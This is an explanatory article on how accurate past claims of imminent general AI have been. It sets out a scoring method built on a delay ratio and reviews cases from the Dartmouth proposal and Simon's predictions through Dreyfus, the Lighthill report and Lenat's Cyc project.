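# How accurate past claims that AI was only a few obstacles from general intelligence have been

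## What counts as a claim that few obstacles remain, and how to score it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or planning a route. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Some of its founders hoped from the beginning to build a machine with the whole range of human ability, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the seventy years since, researchers and later company leaders have repeatedly claimed that only a few obstacles remained before AGI. The obstacles they named have included too little computing power, too few common-sense facts and no way to go on learning. Many also predicted when AGI would arrive. Others make similar claims today, and a good deal of money and policy depends on whether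 to believe them.

AGI here means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but writers define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition and rejects it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten abilities with tests adapted from human psychology, on which OpenAI's GPT-4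 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Most attempts to build such a machine have followed one of two approaches. In symbolic AI, dominant until the 1980s, people write a program's symbols and rules by hand, such as a rule that birds fly unless there is reason to think otherwise. Deep learning replaces handwritten rules with a neural network, which has many layers of simple, connected units that are adjusted using large amounts of data until the network's answers are good. Today's leading systems, including the language models behind chatbots, use deep learning. Researchers compare systems of both kinds on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark stops measuring progress once systems score near the top, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release.

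### The claim and its near relatives

Someone who claims that few obstacles remain says what existing systems lack, and says or implies that so little is missing that general intelligence (or some other large capability) will follow once the missing pieces are in place. Often they also give a date.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) makes an unusually complete claim that few obstacles remain, and a reader can check every part of it. It reviews the abilities on which GPT-5 loses points under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks, Khoja and colleagues. It concludes that one breakthrough, in continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), may be enough when combined with ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% on that definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

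Whether a list of gaps counts as a claim that few obstacles remain depends on how much work the writer thinks is left. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists six problems, including continual learning, and argues from them that AGI is an unknown distance away, because progress in basic science is hard to predict. Continual learning therefore appears on both lists, in support of opposite conclusions. The number of items is also a poor measure of the remaining work, since one word can cover a whole research field, as "generalization" does on the post's list.

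A forecast that gives only a date, such as "Within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists," is a different kind of claim. We can check whether it came true, but if it fails, we don't learn which obstacle the forecaster overlooked. Someone who says that AGI is possible in principle hasn't claimed anything about how far away it is.

The classification in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, makes these differences more exact. It has four types:

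- Timelines and outcome predictions give the date of a milestone.
- Scenarios are conditional: if certain circumstances hold, certain results will follow.
- Plans are a narrower sort of conditional, on which anyone who carries out a given programme will reach a given goal.
- Issues and metastatements cover the problems facing an approach, and general statements about the field, including arguments that something is impossible.

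A claim that few obstacles remain combines several of these types. "Systems lack continual learning" is an issue. "Add it and the result is AGI" is a plan, or a scenario if it doesn't matter to the speaker who adds it. "By 2030" is a timeline.

Each component can fail without the others. If the gaps close and the capability does not follow, the conditional was false. If the gaps stay open past the predicted date, the date was wrong but the conditional remains untested, and the claimant can keep believing it. More unusually, the capability may arrive while a named gap is still open, which means the system did not need that gap closed.

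The Dartmouth organisers made two of these neighbouring claims in one paragraph of their 1955 proposal. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, which no amount of waiting can disprove. They also proposed a two-month study by ten people and expected it to produce a significant advance on one or more of the problems they listed, a prediction that could turn out to be late or wrong. Armstrong and colleagues classify the proposal as a plan.

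### Five questions

The same questions apply to a claim from 1957 and to one from 2025:

1. Did the named gaps close, and when?
2. Did the claimant's own method close them?
3. Did the promised capability follow?
4. What unlisted gaps appeared?
5. What was the delay ratio?

A gap is an ability or resource that a system lacks and that someone says it needs to reach a stated capability. Resources such as memory and processor speed are easy to measure. For abilities, the best evidence is a test that the claimant chose beforehand. Benchmark scores are less reliable, because a model that saw the answers in training can score well while still lacking the ability. Sarma and colleagues describe documented cases in which training data included test material.

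Whose method closed the gap matters when judging the claimant. Suppose a linguist says in 1970 that computers will translate well once people have written enough grammar rules, and decades later good translation comes from networks trained on text. The gap closed, but the linguist was wrong about what closing it would take, which ought to lower confidence in their next forecast. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is hard work and resources applied to a problem in justified confidence that they will be enough, and project managers are often quite good at estimating it. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when they wrote, and for which nobody could have drawn up a schedule. A claimant who thinks a gap needs only grind when it needs insight has misjudged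 it, even if the predicted date turns out to be right.

Whether the capability followed depends on what the claimant promised. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. These stages can be far apart. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. It would be unfair to mark down a researcher who promised a working system if offices were slow to buy it, but a laboratory demonstration does not fulfil a promise that machines will be doing most of the world's work.

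An unlisted gap is an obstacle that the claim did not name and that appeared later. Unlisted gaps are perhaps the most instructive part of any case, and the easiest to abuse, since after a failure someone can always say that the system lacked "understanding". A fair count includes only obstacles that people documented while trying to make the system work. Claimants can also stretch their original list until it covers everything. Someone who named "common sense" as the one missing ingredient can say afterwards that every later difficulty was a matter of common sense, so naming such a broad term deserves little credit for foresight.

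### The delay ratio

The delay ratio is the time a predicted result actually took, divided by the time predicted for it:

delay ratio = (year of arrival − year of claim) ÷ (predicted year − year of claim)

In an invented example, a roboticist says in 2000 that household robots lack only a better grip and a better map of the home, and that by 2010 one will be able to clear any dinner table. If such a robot arrives in 2025, it took 25 years instead of the predicted 10, a ratio of 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the result came on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came early.

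The ratio makes short and long forecasts comparable, but it doesn't show how many years late a result was. A result promised in two years that took five scores 2.5, the same as the robot, though it was three years late and the robot was fifteen. It therefore helps to give the years alongside the ratio.

If no such robot exists at the end of 2026, the ratio is at least 26 ÷ 10, or 2.6, and this lower bound rises by 0.1 with every further year without one. The final ratio is unknown, and there will never be one if the robot is never built. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, because an average over fulfilled claims alone omits the claims that have gone unfulfilled longest.

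Nobody can score a claim as late before its date has passed. If the roboticist makes another claim in 2024 and names 2034, two of the ten years will have passed by 2026. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.2, which is compatible with the robot arriving early, on time or never. We can still check whether the named gaps are closing and whether others have appeared.

A forecast that gives different probabilities for different dates has more than one delay ratio. Khoja's estimates date from October 2025. If a model passed the threshold at the very end of 2030, the ratio would be about 1.6 measured against the 50% date and exactly 1 against the 80% date. Missing a date that the forecaster gave even odds doesn't show that the forecast was bad, and it takes many such forecasts to show whether the odds were right. Phrases like "within our lifetime" are too vague to give a ratio.

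### Misquotation, moving definitions and famous failures

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many published AI predictions back to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He concluded that early researchers were too optimistic, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known quotations. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, denied ever making the most startling forecast that a magazine attributed to him. Other quotations are genuine but lack context. Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that require flexibly handling rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This doubt seems only partly justified, because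 comparative advantage concerns relative cost, and people might still do some jobs even if machines could do them all.

Armstrong and colleagues add a rule to ignore the predictor's later clarifications, because people misremember their own failed predictions as successes. They also ask the reader to set aside what happened afterwards when judging whether a prediction was sensible, as opposed to accurate. They think the Dartmouth proposal was wildly wrong but would have seemed the most reliable estimate available in its day.

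Definitions of success can become stricter or looser over time. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that after each advance, such as in chess or Go, the field used to redraw the boundary to keep machines on the far side of it, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has not arrived yet by others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that one family supported the claim, three did not, and the fifth, which concerns economic substitution, was inconclusive without data on jobs. He did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves less weight than the spread of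 results. The choice of definition has just as large an effect on forecast dates. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Each claim should be scored against the definition the claimant gave at the time, but some claimants gave none. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a test. Even when a claimant names a benchmark, the result can depend on the software used with the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted both remarks, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard software and 99.9% with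 software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

When a claim is loosely worded, Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable version that evidence could refute. They warn against the debater's habit of overstating an opponent's claim while understating one's own. The score also depends on who assigns it. Armstrong's team split the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

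That leaves selection bias, which arises when people study examples because they are famous or easy to find. If a group of experts had forecast slow, patchy progress in 1960, few histories would mention them. A confident forecast that fails makes a better story, so a collection of well-known claims will probably contain too many spectacular failures. Forecasts that underestimate progress attract less notice when they fail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be only 12.7% by mid-2022, which was much too low.

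Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published, as AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People who collect forecasts can add to this bias. When Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation, by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor bet that none would, one dataset recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. AI Impacts estimates that the combined effect on the median forecast is less than a decade. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates the extra optimism of people working on AGI at around two decades at the median. Famous cases can therefore show how and where claims of this kind go wrong, but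 a failure rate calculated from them would mean very little.

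## General problem solving by search, 1955–1973

The best-known AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s solved problems by search. Such a program starts from a situation, such as a chess position or the axioms of logic, and generates the steps that the rules allow until some sequence of them reaches the goal. Proofs, chess games and travel plans are all sequences of steps, so the method seemed likely to work for all of them. Several founders of the field concluded that a program that searched well in one subject already had most of what it needed for the others.

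### One summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) expected the summer workshop to make an advance on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, to form abstractions and concepts, to solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and to improve themselves. They had not yet settled on search as their approach. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate many of the brain's functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

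That was a bold belief in 1955. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four proposers, had designed the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day with 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues observe that anyone who thought such a machine nearly adequate had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. By their account, the assumption seemed reasonable because the proposers had a record of building simple models of hard problems and improving them until they had a useful result or a working machine. Computers were also already doing calculations that had needed highly skilled people, and nobody had grounds to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder.

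The promise for the summer was so modest that it is hard to say whether it was kept. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to Dartmouth a program that proved theorems, surely a kind of problem then reserved for humans, but they had developed it elsewhere. John McCarthy, at least, thought the workshop fell short of his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", as he put it in a 2006 remark that Muehlhauser found in a history of the field. The proposers were also wrong to play down machine capacity. The programs that eventually used language well were neural networks running on computers many millions of times more powerful than the 701.

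### How the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver worked

Newell and Simon wrote their theorem prover, the Logic Theorist, with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It worked on elementary symbolic logic, in which a proof is a sequence of expressions that each follow by fixed rules from axioms or from theorems already proved. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, explained how it worked backwards from the expression it had to prove, using four methods in order:

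1. Substitution: find a known theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables.
2. Detachment: if the target is B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and try to prove A.
3. Forward chaining: if the target is "a implies c" and "a implies b" is known, try to prove "b implies c".
4. Backward chaining: if "b implies c" is known, try to prove "a implies b".

Substitution can finish a proof. Each of the other methods replaces the statement to be proved with a new one, which the program adds to a list of subproblems and tries to prove with the same four methods.

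Suppose the program has to prove "p implies p". Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds a theorem that would give the result if p were true, but p stands for any statement, so it can't be proved. With forward chaining, the program finds the known theorem "p implies (p or p)" and then only has to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

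The Logic Theorist's developers estimated that trying every possibility would take hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. The program relied instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. Before attempting a substitution, for instance, it compared rough descriptions of the target and of each stored theorem (the number of variables and levels of brackets) and ignored theorems that did not match, which left about a tenth of the list.

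Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of modern logic, and let it store each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of them, about half of these in under a minute each. When they erased the stored theorems, it failed to prove one that had earlier taken about ten seconds. It succeeded after they restored a single helpful theorem, but the proof had three steps instead of one and took fifteen minutes, about ninety times as long. They reported that the time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step. Because people also do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order, they counted the result as evidence that the program thought like a person and drew no pessimistic conclusion from it.

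Their next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the search method from the subject. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and applied an operation listed as reducing differences of that kind. If the operation could not be applied yet, making it applicable became a subgoal. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a short run in which the program turns "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds R on the wrong side and swaps the two halves. It then finds an "implies" where the goal has an "or". The first rule it tries would create a subgoal no easier than the current one, so it uses another, which gives "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q produces the goal.

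With a different table of differences and operations, the same program could work on puzzles or algebra as well as logic. But a person had to write each table, and in doing so decide which differences mattered.

In an after-dinner address to operations researchers on 14 November 1957, Simon explained why most of the remaining work seemed to be extending existing methods. The address was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In the extracts that the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, he divides problems into well-structured ones, which people can state in numbers and solve with known techniques, and ill-structured ones, which people solve with judgement and intuition. The second kind includes most of the important decisions executives make. He thought the Logic Theorist had shown that this intuition is heuristic search, and that "any large high-speed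 computer can be programmed" to do it. Newell and colleagues concluded in their paper on the Logic Theorist that "nothing more need be added" to make a successful problem solver.

The weak point is the word "ill-structured". Simon gave three reasons to call a problem ill-structured: its variables are words or symbols instead of numbers, no practical algorithm exists for it, or its goal is vague. The first two apply to proving a theorem. All three apply to drafting a sick-leave policy, his own example, because nobody can state exactly what makes one draft better than another. The Logic Theorist always had an exact goal and an exact list of permitted steps, so its success showed nothing about problems that have neither.

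### Four predictions for 1967

Simon made four predictions in the address, each for the following ten years.

| Prediction | Arrival | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 | 4 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 at the latest | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; perhaps 1997 | About 4, if that date counts |
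| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Not yet | At least 6.9 |

The chess result is the clearest. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the prediction. It won largely through speed, examining up to 200 million positions a second on specially built chips, whereas Newell and colleagues had stressed that their program's success did not depend on "brute force". Deep Blue could only play chess, although the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s had believed, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour.

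How to score the theorem prediction depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but people had come up with the conjecture, and few outside the specialty had heard of it. The theorems AI systems proved in 2026 meet any fair definition of both words.

The music prediction was the closest to existing practice, since Simon could already report that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. It is also the hardest to score. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but the audience was not a panel of critics, and Simon may not have had imitations of Bach in mind. The psychology prediction failed as stated,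 because many psychologists adopted the vocabulary of information processing but relatively few write their theories as programs.

Simon judged the four predictions very differently. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask for a citation, he replied that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He may have meant that three of the four pointed in the right direction, which is fair, but the predictions were for the next ten years.

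### Why a search that works on small problems stops working

A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position. To look ahead by one turn for each side, a program must consider 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and every further turn multiplies the total by 35 again, so looking *d* turns ahead means 35^*d* positions. The computer that ran the Logic Theorist performed about 15,000 operations a second. Suppose, very generously, that it could have examined one chess position per operation:

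| Turns ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | Under a tenth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 34 hours |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 5,800 years |

A game of 80 turns has more than 10^123 possible courses. The rapid growth in possible courses with each added turn is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster machines help little, since one a million times faster could search fewer than four turns further ahead in the same time.

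Heuristics help more. A chess program can abandon a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than a move it has already examined. In the best case, this pruning cuts the eight-turn search from 2.3 trillion positions to about 3 million, which roughly doubles how far ahead the program can look. The number of positions still grows exponentially, but with a smaller base. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough to look almost seven turns ahead without pruning and about thirteen with perfect pruning. Search eventually succeeded at chess because the rules are exact, pruning never discards the best move, and hardware improved for forty years. Most problems outside games lack the first two advantages.

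It is debatable whether the combinatorial explosion was an unlisted gap. The Dartmouth proposal had already noted that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient, and Newell and Simon used heuristics to address this problem. But Simon did not mention the explosion in his address as something still to overcome. The optimists missed that a heuristic good enough for three-step proofs might be of little use for thirty-step ones, even though the Logic Theorist's timings suggested this.

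### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon's better-known sentence of 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, comes from an essay on an assigned question, whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) points out that Simon carefully distinguished work that suits machines from work that suits people. His list of human strengths, which would also have served as a good list of what machines lacked, included work in rough surroundings and the use of the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". Langlois finds that the essay's economic predictions have held up remarkably well, but the twenty-year forecast was about technology, and it failed. No machine could do all human work in 1980 and none can in 2026, so the delay ratio is at least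 66 ÷ 20, or 3.3.

Marvin Minsky was more cautious in 1961 than people tend to remember. He wrote that machines "may" surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". At a panel discussion that year, he considered it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 needed only a larger memory to be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. He was also willing to bet that the same machine could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

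By 1967 Minsky had dropped the qualification. His list of what machines could already do included playing games, learning to play them, handling abstract mathematical problems and dealing with ordinary-language expressions. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline was between 1992 and 1997. People can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems of 2026 satisfy the prediction, but the delay ratio is at least about 2 either way.

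A third forecast attributed to Minsky should not be counted as his, because he denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that within months of reaching that level its powers would be "incalculable".

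A denial alone would prove little, but there is other evidence against the article, much of it collected by Muehlhauser. Bertram Raphael, who helped build the robot, Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place, because the team was changing computers throughout the visit, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled Shakey's name. He wrote that with suitable equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months, but according to a later historian it could barely negotiate straight corridors. Parts of the article also fit badly with the quotation. It reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were starting a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and that Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had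 a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch.

Minsky later claimed that he had really agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, so his later claim isn't good evidence of what he thought in 1970 either. His 1967 prediction is the one to judge him by, because he published it under his own name.

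### Machine translation

Translation researchers went through the same sequence a little earlier. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its developers had chosen sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. On this view, the remaining work was to add more words and rules.

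Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work on the problem full time, came to think otherwise. In 1960 he asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. No grammar or dictionary contains that fact, and a program would need a huge number of similar facts. Bar-Hillel thought giving a machine a whole encyclopedia of such knowledge was out of the question. Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth proposers, reached a similar but milder conclusion in 1963. He wrote that first-rate translation would require at least a primitive notion of meaning, and he called this next step "a rather formidable one".

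In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that computers could translate most passages at least understandably. If that counts as success, it took sixty years rather than the five Dostert predicted, or 12 times as long. Neither side had foreseen how it would happen. Bar-Hillel was right that dictionaries and grammar would not be enough, but programs that learned from very large collections of text eventually handled many such ambiguities without anyone writing the encyclopedia.

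The mistake made in 1954 was later called the first-step fallacy. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, defined it as the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. According to the article, researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. Bar-Hillel's example shows another obstacle. The Georgetown program would have failed on "pen" even with only two possibilities to consider, because it had no way to tell which was right.

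### Dreyfus and his critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough contemporary case against search. The RAND Corporation had hired him as a consultant, through his brother Stuart, to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led there (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that early successes had encouraged people to believe that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so that a program for simple ones would extend to the rest. But he found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case stalled after a promising start.

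He explained the stagnation by three things people do that, he thought, no step-by-step program could:

- Fringe consciousness is the background awareness that draws a chess player's attention to a promising part of the board before any counting of moves begins.
- Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see which features of a problem matter. The General Problem Solver did not have to do this, since its programmers had chosen the features in advance.
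- Ambiguity tolerance lets a listener understand a sentence well enough for the occasion without first ruling out all its other meanings.

Dreyfus distinguished four types of intelligent activity and held that only two of them, roughly rote association and simple formal tasks, could do without these abilities. He thought real progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain.

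Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. Papert answered at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, arguing that the paper's errors were "not occasional". He said that Dreyfus kept treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed, and that his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was "nothing but muddle". The first objection is a good one, and later events supported it. In 1967 a chess program from MIT beat Dreyfus, to the delight of his opponents. The loss embarrassed him, but he was an amateur, and one game was weak evidence about whether the program's methods would ever beat a master.

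Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original paper he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also thought the researchers who replied had often misrepresented Dreyfus, partly because Dreyfus's wording was loose. Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument concerned digital computers running the symbolic programs of the day. Armstrong and colleagues also rate the paper highly, but they take him to be making the stronger claim about digital computers in general, because he wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near and that the long-term future lay with "non-digital automata".

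Dreyfus was wrong about that stronger claim. Wollowski (2024), in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, revisits Dreyfus's four stalled areas and judges that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving. Those networks run on digital computers, though they resemble what Dreyfus asked for in one respect, since nobody writes out their rules for recognising a face or resolving an ambiguous word. His criticism of hand-programmed search has therefore held up much better than his view of what would have to replace it.

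How much credit Dreyfus deserves is still disputed. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of the analysis by Armstrong's team, one reader compares him to a stopped clock, since someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will often be right for a while without teaching us anything. Armstrong replies that Dreyfus also gave correct reasons. That seems the better view of the 1965 paper, and it supports trusting Dreyfus's account of why particular programs were failing, but not his forecasts in general.

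Shannon's predictions may have been more accurate than either side's. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine whose components worked together in large groups, with no single component having an easily described job. He warned that such a machine would be very difficult for people to invent. Two years later he wrote that simulated networks of neurons had "a long-range future", but that he expected little that was spectacular within a decade or two. He did not predict when general intelligence would arrive.

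### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for advice on whether to keep supporting AI. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids, and he described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The council published it in 1973 with comments by four scientists who knew the field (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

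Lighthill sorted AI into three categories: practical automation (A), the use of computers to study the brain (C), and work meant to connect the two, including general-purpose robots (B). According to the article *Lighthill report* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he considered category B a failure. He found robots that combined hand-eye coordination with common-sense problem solving entirely disappointing, and said chess programs still played no better than human amateurs. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, which soon made general methods too slow as problems grew. The programs that did work relied on detailed heuristics that people had written for one particular problem.

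McCarthy criticized Lighthill's survey in a review, remarking that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors without referring to any specific paper. Lighthill still described the state of general problem solvers accurately, but his forecast was less accurate. He expected that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B. In 1998, 25 years later, laboratories were still building general-purpose robots, and a computer had beaten the world chess champion the year before.

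The British government used the report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding fell at around the same time. Historians disagree about how severe the slump was, and the historian Nils Nilsson dates the start of a boom to 1975. Nilsson also recalled that during the 1970s the field largely gave up on general problem solvers, because they had proved very hard to build, and turned to programs that held the knowledge of human experts.

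## Common sense written by hand: the Cyc project

In the 1970s, expert systems replaced general problem solvers. They relied on rules that their builders collected by interviewing specialists. A medical system might hold several hundred rules linking symptoms and test results to infections. By the early 1980s companies were selling expert systems, mostly for narrow tasks such as checking customers' computer orders or advising on oil drilling. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had the much larger aim of giving programs common sense. He thought AI programs of every kind were failing because they lacked it, and that people could supply it by writing it down.

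### The expert-systems boom and the 1984 panel

Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, described the exhibition hall at that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrated some of the field's first commercial products. A panel at the same meeting discussed whether the boom would end badly. The published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), opens with Drew McDermott of Yale describing a worst case in which, within five years, the American military's AI programme collapses, Japan's "fifth generation" computer project makes no progress, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely but worth guarding against.

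Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried most about large companies that were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. When the groups disappointed them, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people in government. A colleague had once told Schank that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticised people for seeing a few systems working and concluding that all it took was more of the same, perhaps 30,000 rules.

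Other speakers were calmer. Ron Ohlander, from the military research agency DARPA, recalled that speech research had lost its funding in the 1970s for political reasons, but he put the chances of a repeat at "nil". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built a successful system for configuring computer orders, expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying. When someone asked him which other systems had succeeded, he named several but could not say how much money they saved.

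The pessimists were closer to the truth. By the end of the decade, the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed and many of the start-ups were gone. But a program that configured orders correctly had done what its builders promised, because they had not promised it would lead to general intelligence.

### What Lenat thought was missing

Lenat came to his diagnosis through two programs he had written. *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a history based on archival research, describes how the first, AM, started from simple ideas about sets and rediscovered the prime numbers, then stopped finding anything interesting. The second, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb for itself. It helped Lenat win a tournament of simulated space battles two years running, but it too eventually stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw analogies from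 an enormous store of everyday knowledge.

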